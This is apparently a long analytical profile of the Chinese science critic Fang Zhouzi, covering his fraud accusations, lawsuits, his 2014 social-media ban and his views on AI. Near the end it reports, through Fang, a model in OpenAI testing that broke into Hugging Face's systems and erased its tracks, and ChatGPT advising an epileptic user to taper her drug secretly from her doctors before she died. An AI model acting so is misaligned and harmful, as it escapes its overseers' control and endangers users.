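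Surgeons outside China mostly could not repeat Xiao's results. A team in Tübingen, Germany, operated on eight people with spinal cord injuries and followed them for an average of 41 months. None could start urinating at will, although Xiao was in the operating room for the first two operations, according to Urology Times' *Bladder function not achieved with nerve re-routing in spinal cord injured patients* (2010). Rasmussen and colleagues also reported negative results in patients with spinal cord lesions, and Xiao (2015) responded in the *Journal of Urology*.

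The best results from abroad came from Michigan, where Xiao had helped the surgeons with his technique. Peters, Gilmer and colleagues (2014), in *US Pilot Study of Lumbar to Sacral Nerve Rerouting*, followed 13 people with spina bifida, mostly children, for three years. They counted seven successes, defined as patients who emptied at least half the bladder when urinating and used a catheter no more than once a day, with healthy kidneys and no loss of leg function. Eight of the ten who returned at three years said they would have the operation again. But nine of those ten still leaked urine, and one patient, who did not return, had a permanently weak foot. Only one of the eight who could urinate did so by scratching, while the others strained. This study also had no control group. Peters and colleagues doubted that detethering explained the improvement, because it usually helps within about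 five months and some of their patients had got worse at six months before they improved.

*Lack of efficacy of an intradural somatic-to-autonomic nerve anastomosis (Xiao procedure)* (Tuite et al., 2016) tested this in 20 children with spina bifida who already needed detethering. Ten were randomly assigned to detethering alone and ten to detethering plus the Xiao procedure. For three years, neither the families nor the investigators who examined the children knew which children had had which surgery. Some children in both groups passed a little urine when scratched, but not reliably, and always less than a fifth of what the bladder could hold. The children with rerouted nerves did no better. No child in either group became continent, and the Xiao group had longer operations and more wound infections.

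Ten children is a small group, but large enough to test a claimed success rate of 85%. If the operation worked that often, the chance of it failing in all ten would be below one in a hundred million. Even if the true success rate were one in four, all ten would fail only about 6% of the time. The operation could still have a smaller benefit, or help some other kind of patient.

So Fang was right to distrust Xiao's 85% figure. His own figure of "zero" was careless as a count of patients who improved, and he had no controlled trial to support it at the time. But as an estimate of what the nerve rerouting itself adds, it has proved much closer to the evidence than Xiao's.

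### From professors to celebrities

Shortly before the attack, Fang had begun to target people much better known than professors. In 2010 he questioned the doctorate of Tang Jun, a former head of Microsoft China. Fang said it came from Pacific Western University, not from the California Institute of Technology as claimed. The US Government Accountability Office had labelled Pacific Western a diploma mill, a business that sells degrees for little or no study. Tang later said he had not faked his qualifications, and Fang called him a scoundrel.

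These disputes took place largely on Weibo, where an accusation could reach a mass audience within hours. In late 2011 Fang used the site to attack Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google in China, over Lee's autobiography. Bill Powell (2011) reviewed Fang's claims for *Fortune*, and they illustrate Fang's method well. Fang picks a checkable statement, compares it with public documents or the person's own dates, and treats a mismatch as dishonesty.

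Lee had written that he and Barack Obama used to fall asleep in the same political science class at Columbia University. Fang questioned why a computer science student would have been in that class. Lee posted his transcript, which showed that he had taken a political science class, but admitted that he did not remember Obama and had heard about him from a classmate years later.

Lee had also described himself as one of seven executives on a committee that advised Bill Gates at Microsoft. Fang found 21 senior vice-presidents listed in the company's annual reports, but not Lee. However, a list of vice-presidents does not show who sat on a committee, and the *New York Times* had named Lee as a member in 2001. Lee replied that he had never claimed to be among the company's most senior executives. Fang then mocked him for posing as a "student" of Steve Jobs, because Lee and Jobs had worked at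 Apple at different times. The book said only that Lee had been lucky to learn and grow near Jobs, Gates and Eric Schmidt.

Fang was most clearly right about Lee's academic title, as he had been about Xiao's. Lee wrote that he had taught computer science at Carnegie Mellon University as the youngest associate professor in its history, but he had been an assistant professor, one rank lower. He blamed nuances lost in translation, which is not very convincing because Chinese has a separate, common term for assistant professor. Powell agreed with Fang but thought the error hardly mattered for a venture capitalist who did not need a university job. Lee offered the English version of the book free on Amazon so that readers could judge for themselves.

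In 2012 Fang accused his next big target, Han Han, a novelist, racing driver and hugely popular blogger, of publishing work that his father had written. Fang had few records to check, and argued mostly from the texts, which he thought a teenager could not have produced, and from interviews in which Han seemed vague about his own books. Han denied the accusation, published handwritten manuscripts and sued. Neither man's evidence settles much, since some teenagers are precocious writers and manuscripts in Han's handwriting don't prove that he composed them. Fang's evidence was a much weaker basis for a public accusation than a false entry on a publication list.

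In early 2013, Fang accused Ping Fu, the Chinese-born head of the American software company Geomagic, of inventing parts of her memoir, *Bend, Not Break*, which described a brutal childhood during the Cultural Revolution. (Some accounts date the accusation to January 2012, but the book came out at the very end of that year.) Fu published corrections and clarifications on 1 February 2013. She conceded that Fang's analysis of one story, about Red Guards killing a teacher with horses, was probably more accurate than her childhood memory, but she stood by the book as a whole. Fang continued his personal attacks and called the *Daily Beast*, which had reported on the dispute, "the shame of American journalism".

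Fang and Cui Yongyuan, a well-known television host who opposed genetically modified food, insulted each other on Weibo, and each sued the other. A court found that each had defamed the other, and ordered both to delete posts, apologise and pay each other 45,000 yuan in damages and costs. Both appealed, and Fang argued that his words had a factual basis and were a reasonable response to Cui's. A higher court in Beijing rejected both appeals, as Sun and Liu reported for the news site Huanqiu.

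### The John Maddox Prize

In November 2012, during these disputes, Fang shared the first John Maddox Prize with Simon Wessely, a British psychiatrist who had faced threats over his research on chronic fatigue syndrome. The judges honoured Fang mainly for his earlier work, citing his criticism of nucleic acid supplements and of official support for Chinese medicine, and the hostility he faced from his targets. They also credited him with opening a forum for criticism in a scientific community that otherwise had none. The announcement said that, as an outsider, he had "done much of what the scientific community aims, but often fails, to do". Six years earlier, *Nature*'s editors had criticised his role in policing Chinese science.

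### Accusations against Fang

"Professor Muddle" complained to *Science* about an article Fang had written for the newspaper *Southern Weekend*. The article appeared on 4 October 2001, three weeks after *Science* had published a brain-scanning study of moral judgement by Joshua Greene and four colleagues. Both discuss a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people would switch it to a track where it kills one person, but most would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Greene's team suggested that pushing someone provokes more emotion.

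Li printed passages from the two texts side by side. Fang's article covers the trolley, the footbridge and a third version with a looped track in the same order as Greene's paper, often in almost the same words. Greene and colleagues write that one explanation "runs into trouble" with the looped track, and Fang uses the equivalent Chinese phrase at the same point. He also ends with their closing question, whether understanding moral judgement will change how people judge. Bian Jianchao, an associate professor at Fudan University's medical school, counted 529 of the article's 1,698 characters as translation of Greene's results and said Fang should have labelled it a translated compilation. Fang answered the next day by calling him shameless and feeble-minded.

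Fang also argued that nobody could have mistaken the article for his own research, because it credited the experiment to psychologists at Princeton University and the version on New Threads gave the reference to *Science*. He said that a popular newspaper article needs no references and may consist entirely of other people's findings, as long as the author explains them in his own words. According to Li, *Science* replied that the article was unacceptable by the standards of American journalism because it named neither the researchers nor the journal. But the journal added that a charge of plagiarism would be hard to sustain, because Fang had credited Princeton and, as far as the writer of the reply could tell from a translation, had not copied the text directly.

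Fang's defence works for the experiment but less well for the philosophical part, where he followed Greene's argument step by step without attributing it. "In his own words" overstates how much Fang reworded several of the passages that Li compares. This looks like close paraphrase with too little credit, which is a real fault, though a smaller one than claiming someone else's experiment.

*Legal Weekly* also reported that an article Fang wrote for the *Economic Observer* and reprinted in two books plagiarised a 2001 online piece by Ying He. Fang denies this. Robert Root-Bernstein, a professor at Michigan State University, where Fang had studied, complained that Fang's 1995 post on ACT plagiarised an essay of his published by Oxford University Press. Fang apologised for not crediting him but denied plagiarism and copyright infringement. Soon afterwards he accused Root-Bernstein of having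 belonged to a pseudoscience group. Root-Bernstein had written a book questioning whether HIV alone causes AIDS, but this had no bearing on his complaint.

The last accusation was about a fund to pay for Fang's security, which Peng Jian had started a few days after the hammer attack and continued to run. In December 2015 Wang Zhi'an, a journalist at China Central Television, alleged that the fund's supervisory committee had not done its job, that there was almost no internal auditing, and that 179,392 yuan of supporters' donations had been spent on a vehicle for Peng's law firm. These allegations bear most directly on Peng, who controlled the money.

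## Banned in China and writing from the United States, 2014 to 2026

In October 2014 Fang lost his accounts on China's main social media sites, most of them within about half an hour, after he criticised the nationalist blogger Zhou Xiaoping. Earlier that month, President Xi Jinping had praised Zhou at a televised forum for writers and artists, and had urged him and another blogger, Hua Qianfang, to keep writing works with "positive energy". Until then Zhou, a 33-year-old former soldier, had attracted mainly a fringe audience of angry nationalists, according to Benton's *Patriot Blogger Embodies Beijing's Web Vision*. Propaganda officials now promoted him as a model for the Chinese internet.

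In one essay, "Broken Dreams in America", Zhou wrote that American workers earned $3 to $5 an hour and that a meal at a roadside cafe cost $20 to $40 a head. The federal minimum wage was then $7.25, though employers could pay tipped staff less. Fang, who had spent years in the United States, answered the essay point by point, with references. He wrote that Zhou had "sleepwalked" through America and asked, "Does he think netizens are as easy to fool as politicians?" Zhou had never been there. "I haven't been abroad," he said, but he had "many overseas friends" (The World, 2016).

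According to a sympathetic blog post, *Fang Zhouzi Erased from China's Social Media* (2014), Zhou had already attacked Fang during the Xiao Chuanguo affair, in a post whose title promised harmony once the world was rid of Fang. Zhou had also accused Kai-Fu Lee, one of Fang's own targets, of faking cancer.

Fang's rebuttal spread quickly, then began to disappear. When he protested, Weibo suspended his account, and thirty minutes later his blogs were gone too. The sympathetic blog reports removals from at least three major sites, and China Digital Times (2014) names two of the companies, Tencent and Sina, which runs Weibo. Radio Free Asia reported on 22 October that the ban resulted from his criticism of Zhou.

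The source of the order is only partly known. China Digital Times reports that "the authorities" told websites to delete the essay, but it doesn't name an office, and it mentions the closed accounts separately. Rival companies closed Fang's accounts on the same evening, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so a common order is by far the best explanation. It is not known how high up that order came from. The censors also blocked searches for Zhou's name. When Liu Xuesong, a newspaper columnist in Zhejiang, appealed for tolerance of both men, his article disappeared from the web too. Officials apparently wanted to remove the whole argument, including the side that supported Zhou, whom they favoured.

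Fang moved to Twitter, now X, where he posts as @fangshimin. The World reports that his following there almost doubled overnight. But China blocks the site, so it was a poor replacement for Weibo. It is unclear how many readers he lost, because the sympathetic blog mentions hundreds of thousands of followers per account in one paragraph and "millions of fans" in another.

He has lived in the United States since the ban. By 2026 he was also publishing on the newsletter platform Substack, where his memoir appeared in instalments. The posts discussed below, from October to December 2026, each have a free opening followed by a part for paying subscribers, and this report describes only the free openings. A scientist whom Fang accuses on Substack may therefore have to pay to read the full accusation, whereas accusations on New Threads were free for anyone to read.

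### Evidence from PubPeer

On 5 December 2026 Fang accused three of China's best-known biologists, Yan Ning, Shi Yigong and Rao Yi, of publishing papers with fabricated data "in batches". Other people had found the evidence and posted it on PubPeer, an American website where readers report problems in published papers, anonymously or by name.

The case that drew the most attention concerns a *Nature* paper published on 10 June 2026 by the team of Yan, who heads the Shenzhen Medical Academy of Research and Translation. The paper shows how three animal toxins attach to Nav1.6, a protein channel that lets sodium into nerve cells. The PubPeer comments are about electrical recordings of how the channel behaves with and without a toxin, which are a supporting part of the paper.

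In early November an anonymous user compared the numbers behind two of the paper's graphs. Both showed the normal channel treated with bullet-ant toxin, in 14 recordings each. *颜宁团队Nature论文被指篡改数据，被疑学术不端* (2026), published by the Shanghai news site 观察者网, describes the comparison in detail. Of 404 values, 380 were identical and 24 differed. The 380 matches are not suspicious, since two graphs of the same recordings should match, but news reports often led with them.

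The other 24 are much harder to explain. In each, the value in the main graph was closer to 1 than its counterpart in the supplementary graph. Some had an extra digit (0.903766 became 0.9903766), some had one digit changed (1.135062 became 1.035062), and some had become 1. If the changes had gone towards or away from 1 at random, all 24 would go towards it about once in 17 million tries, so somebody, or some procedure, moved them in that direction.

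Why 1? Researchers scale such recordings so that 1 stands for the channel's maximum response. They then fit a Boltzmann curve, an S-shaped function of voltage:

response = 1 / (1 + exp((V½ − V) / k))

Here V is the voltage, V½ is the voltage at which the response reaches half its maximum, and k sets how steeply the response rises. At high voltages the curve flattens out near 1. Values closer to 1 there make the points look tidier and the experiment look more consistent than it was.

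Later comments, some from a second anonymous user, described similar problems elsewhere in the paper. A value of 8.58157 in one table was 1 in another, and −0.4303 appeared without its minus sign. In another pair of graphs, a recording made with a cone-snail toxin and one made without any toxin had the same value at zero millivolts, 0.017977.

Jin Xueqin of Tsinghua University, who shared responsibility for the paper and supervised all its electrical recordings, answered on PubPeer on 4 December. Zhao and Diao (2026), in *通讯作者公开回应！颜宁团队被质疑论文新进展*, report her explanation that researchers commonly remove unreliable points from the flat part of the curve before fitting it, and that the differences between the files came from identifying those points. She said the team should have uploaded a version with the points removed. She gave much the same answer to the other comments.

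Yan replied the same day in a Weibo post, which 科技日报's *刚刚，颜宁回应“Nature论文被指篡改数据”* (2026) reprints. She said her co-workers in China had told her that the original data were genuine and the results repeatable. She explained that several postdoctoral researchers handled what she loosely called the "garbage data zone" differently, with some deleting the points and others setting them to 1 or close to it. They had produced many intermediate files while discussing the methods and showing trainees how little the choice affected the fit. Separately, a collaborator in the United States had found a column pasted out of line and was asking for a correction. Yan did not name that paper, but it may be one of two older *Nature Communications* papers from her time at Princeton that commenters had also questioned.

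Part of this explanation is plausible. To calculate how readily a channel conducts, researchers divide the current by the gap between the applied voltage and the voltage at which the current reverses. Near the reversal point that gap is close to zero, so the result can shoot up or change sign. A reading of 8.58 where the maximum should be 1 looks like this kind of error, and a researcher might well replace it with 1. It is less clear why anyone would put an extra 9 inside 0.903766, which was not an extreme value. The explanation also doesn't obviously cover the matching 0.017977, since it lies near 0 and belongs to two different conditions. The original recordings should settle most of these questions.

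Nobody has ruled yet. 罗 (2026) reports in *颜宁Nature论文共同通讯作者靳雪芹在PubPeer作出作者回复* that Jin has contacted *Nature* and that the academic committee of Yan's academy is organising a review by outside experts at Yan's request. The committee that picks the experts belongs to the institution Yan runs, though the experts themselves may be independent.

Without waiting, Fang described three methods of fabrication in Yan's papers: copying one experiment's data into another, copying data and then altering a few digits, and running one set of data through a formula to produce a new set. He argued that authors can pass off plain copying as a slip, but not the altered digits or the formula. That ranking of the evidence is sensible, but ruling out a slip does not prove fraud, because Jin's explanation was that people changed the numbers deliberately but did not intend to deceive anyone. A popular fraud-busting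 blogger known as Geng was more careful, finding coincidence a far-fetched explanation for the patterns but saying that the available information did not establish deliberate fabrication.

Fang also wrote that Yan had given no specific answer. By then her Weibo post and Jin's reply had been public for about a day.

Fang's post is the main account for the papers by Shi and Rao, and it mentions no ruling by a journal or university. Shi, a structural biologist, supervised Yan's doctorate. In September 2026 PubPeer users questioned two papers from his laboratory. A co-author of one, published in *Nature Communications* in 2021, replied that there had been a slip and that the authors would correct it. The other, published in *Nature* in 2025, is about how the antibody IgE sets off allergic reactions. Fang says that two of its experimental results agree to nine significant figures and that the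 authors have not responded.

The complaints about Rao, a neurobiologist at Peking University, date from May 2026 and also involve two papers, one on bile acids and one on sleep. Fang says that both contain faked images or data. Five users commented on the sleep paper. Fang's most striking example from that paper is a group of four measurements that differ before the decimal point but have the same three digits after it. He says this pattern occurs several times in a row and calls it absolutely impossible. If the decimals were random, the chance of such a match would be one in a billion, but subtracting the same background value from whole-number readings would also produce identical decimals. This may not be what happened in Rao's laboratory, but somebody should rule it out before calling the data invented.

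Fang had relayed other people's evidence before, since most of the early cases on New Threads also began with tips. But he knew who those informants were and did some checking before he posted. Accusers on PubPeer can stay anonymous, but the numbers are public, any reader can repeat the comparison, and the authors can answer on the same page. This addresses some of the complaints Fang's critics made in 2006. Fang's own post also came from PubPeer, which he says was the real source of Geng's exposures, probably through people who passed them on.

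His style has not mellowed, as he showed in a quarrel over English that has no bearing on whether Rao's data are sound. On 21 November, after Shi had boasted that he wrote English better than 90% of Americans, Fang replied that an able American high-school student could write better than Shi and that Rao's English was worse than an American primary-school pupil's. By Fang's account, Rao had ignored years of fraud accusations but answered the remark about his English with two long articles. The title of one means roughly "Quite a few old people are irrational these days: a reply to Dr Fang". Fang had earlier corrected two of Rao's English e-mails, which did contain many mistakes, and posted the results, but Rao had not reacted. After the two articles, Fang blamed Rao's poor writing on low intelligence.

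### Fang on artificial intelligence

Fang holds that AI has no real intelligence, however well it performs. On 3 November 2026 Fang recalled that when ChatGPT first appeared it could not do simple addition reliably, and that people laughed at it and took the errors as evidence that it was not intelligent. Language models have since become very good at mathematics. Fang says they have not become cleverer, and attributes the improvement to an enormous capacity for association and finding patterns, which happens to suit mathematics and programming.

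He does not play down the results. He writes that a Fields medallist at Berkeley has stopped grading homework because nobody can tell which students used AI. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers solving about 400 difficult problems, many of them famous.

Whether these proofs are compatible with "no intelligence" depends on what the word means. A proof can't show whether the models are conscious or understand things as people do. But if intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems that nobody has solved before, the models have it. The problems were open, so the models could not have looked up the answers. "Finding patterns" may be a fair description of how they did it, but it doesn't limit what they can do. Failing at sums once counted as evidence against intelligence, and it's hard to see what would count as evidence for it if 400 proofs do not.

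On 2 October Fang discussed the alarm that followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Fang dismissed extinction by a superintelligence as the idea of people who have consumed too much science fiction. He argued that present systems have no real intelligence, let alone superintelligence. But he thinks a major disaster from AI that escapes control is possible and increasingly likely.

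His reason is that AI can now write its own code. The big companies want to build models that improve themselves again and again, each version faster and more capable than the last. Humans still supply some of the judgement. If they one day drop out of the process, he writes, AI would evolve as living things do and might get out of control. He gives an example from that summer, in which a model under internal testing at OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and erased its tracks. OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. (Fang adds that Hugging Face's chief executive still considers the dangers exaggerated, and compared AI companies' warnings to an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming.)

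The comparison with evolution is a good one, but it undercuts his dismissal of extinction. Evolution and viruses have no intelligence, yet both can do things that people are unable to stop. So loss of control does not require "real" intelligence, and the lack of it can't be what makes extinction impossible. Fang would need another reason to think the disaster would stop short of extinction, such as the practical difficulty of killing everyone or the chance that people would notice in time. There are serious arguments of this kind, and he may well be right that extinction is unlikely, but the argument he gives does not show it.

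Two days later Fang turned to China, where he said nobody would be allowed to hold such a debate. That is too strong, because Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist at Tsinghua, has signed international statements on catastrophic risks from AI. Fang's main target was a deputy dean at Peking University named Lin, who had predicted that China would certainly beat the United States in AI within three to five years. One of Lin's reasons was the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*), the concentration of state resources on a single goal. Fang pointed out that the United States leads without such a system. He argued that the system helps China win gold medals in events that few other countries care about but has done nothing for Chinese football, and that AI is a field everyone cares about.

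He has the stronger argument, although he overstates the American lead by calling it "far ahead". In late 2026 the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months, a gap that could close within Lin's three to five years. If it does, the whole-nation system won't necessarily deserve the credit, because competing companies build China's leading models, while the state trains its divers.

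Fang refuses to use AI in his own work. Hu Xijin, a prominent Chinese commentator, had defended himself over AI-written text by doubting that any prolific writer still managed without such tools. Fang (2026) replied in *为什么我从不用AI查资料、代笔写作？* that he manages without them. He wrote that AI summaries leave out important facts and invent others, and that when he checked the sources in Google's AI answers, some did not contain the claims attributed to them. He prefers to go through search results one at a time.

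The problem he describes is real. *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (林, 2026) reports on a letter in *The Lancet* that May about AI-invented references in the biomedical literature. But Fang caught Google's errors by opening the sources, and anyone who does that can use AI to find material without trusting its summary. His argument against using AI for fact-checking is weaker. He says that AI may call a true statement false or a false one true, but so may human checkers, and he gives no error rate for either. On X he blocks people who use Elon Musk's chatbot to check his posts, because he finds it insulting. Since he has spent twenty-five years correcting others, he might be expected to consider these corrections, which can be right even if a chatbot produced them.

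Fang (2026), in *从AI害死亚马逊中国员工说起*, bases his warning about medical advice on the death of a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy. A new drug controlled her seizures but affected her speech and thinking, and after Amazon laid her off she feared failing job interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about lowering the dose. By Fang's account, it drew up a 25-day plan for stopping the drug completely, advised her not to tell her doctors, praised her for avoiding a blood test that would have revealed the change, and told her that the returning seizures were a normal part of withdrawal. She died within days of taking the last dose. Her parents found the conversations on her phone and are suing OpenAI, which says it withdrew that version of ChatGPT in February and that newer versions do not have the problem.

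Fang answers that closing one loophole leaves others, just as programmers never catch every bug. He also blames a wider habit of treating chatbots as friends who know more than any doctor. The woman had exchanged more than 200,000 messages with ChatGPT over three years. A single case cannot show how often chatbots give dangerous advice, or whether people would do better without them. But if Fang describes the conversations accurately, the worst advice was to keep the doctors from finding out, because withdrawing epilepsy drugs too quickly can cause fatal seizures and patients therefore do it under medical supervision.
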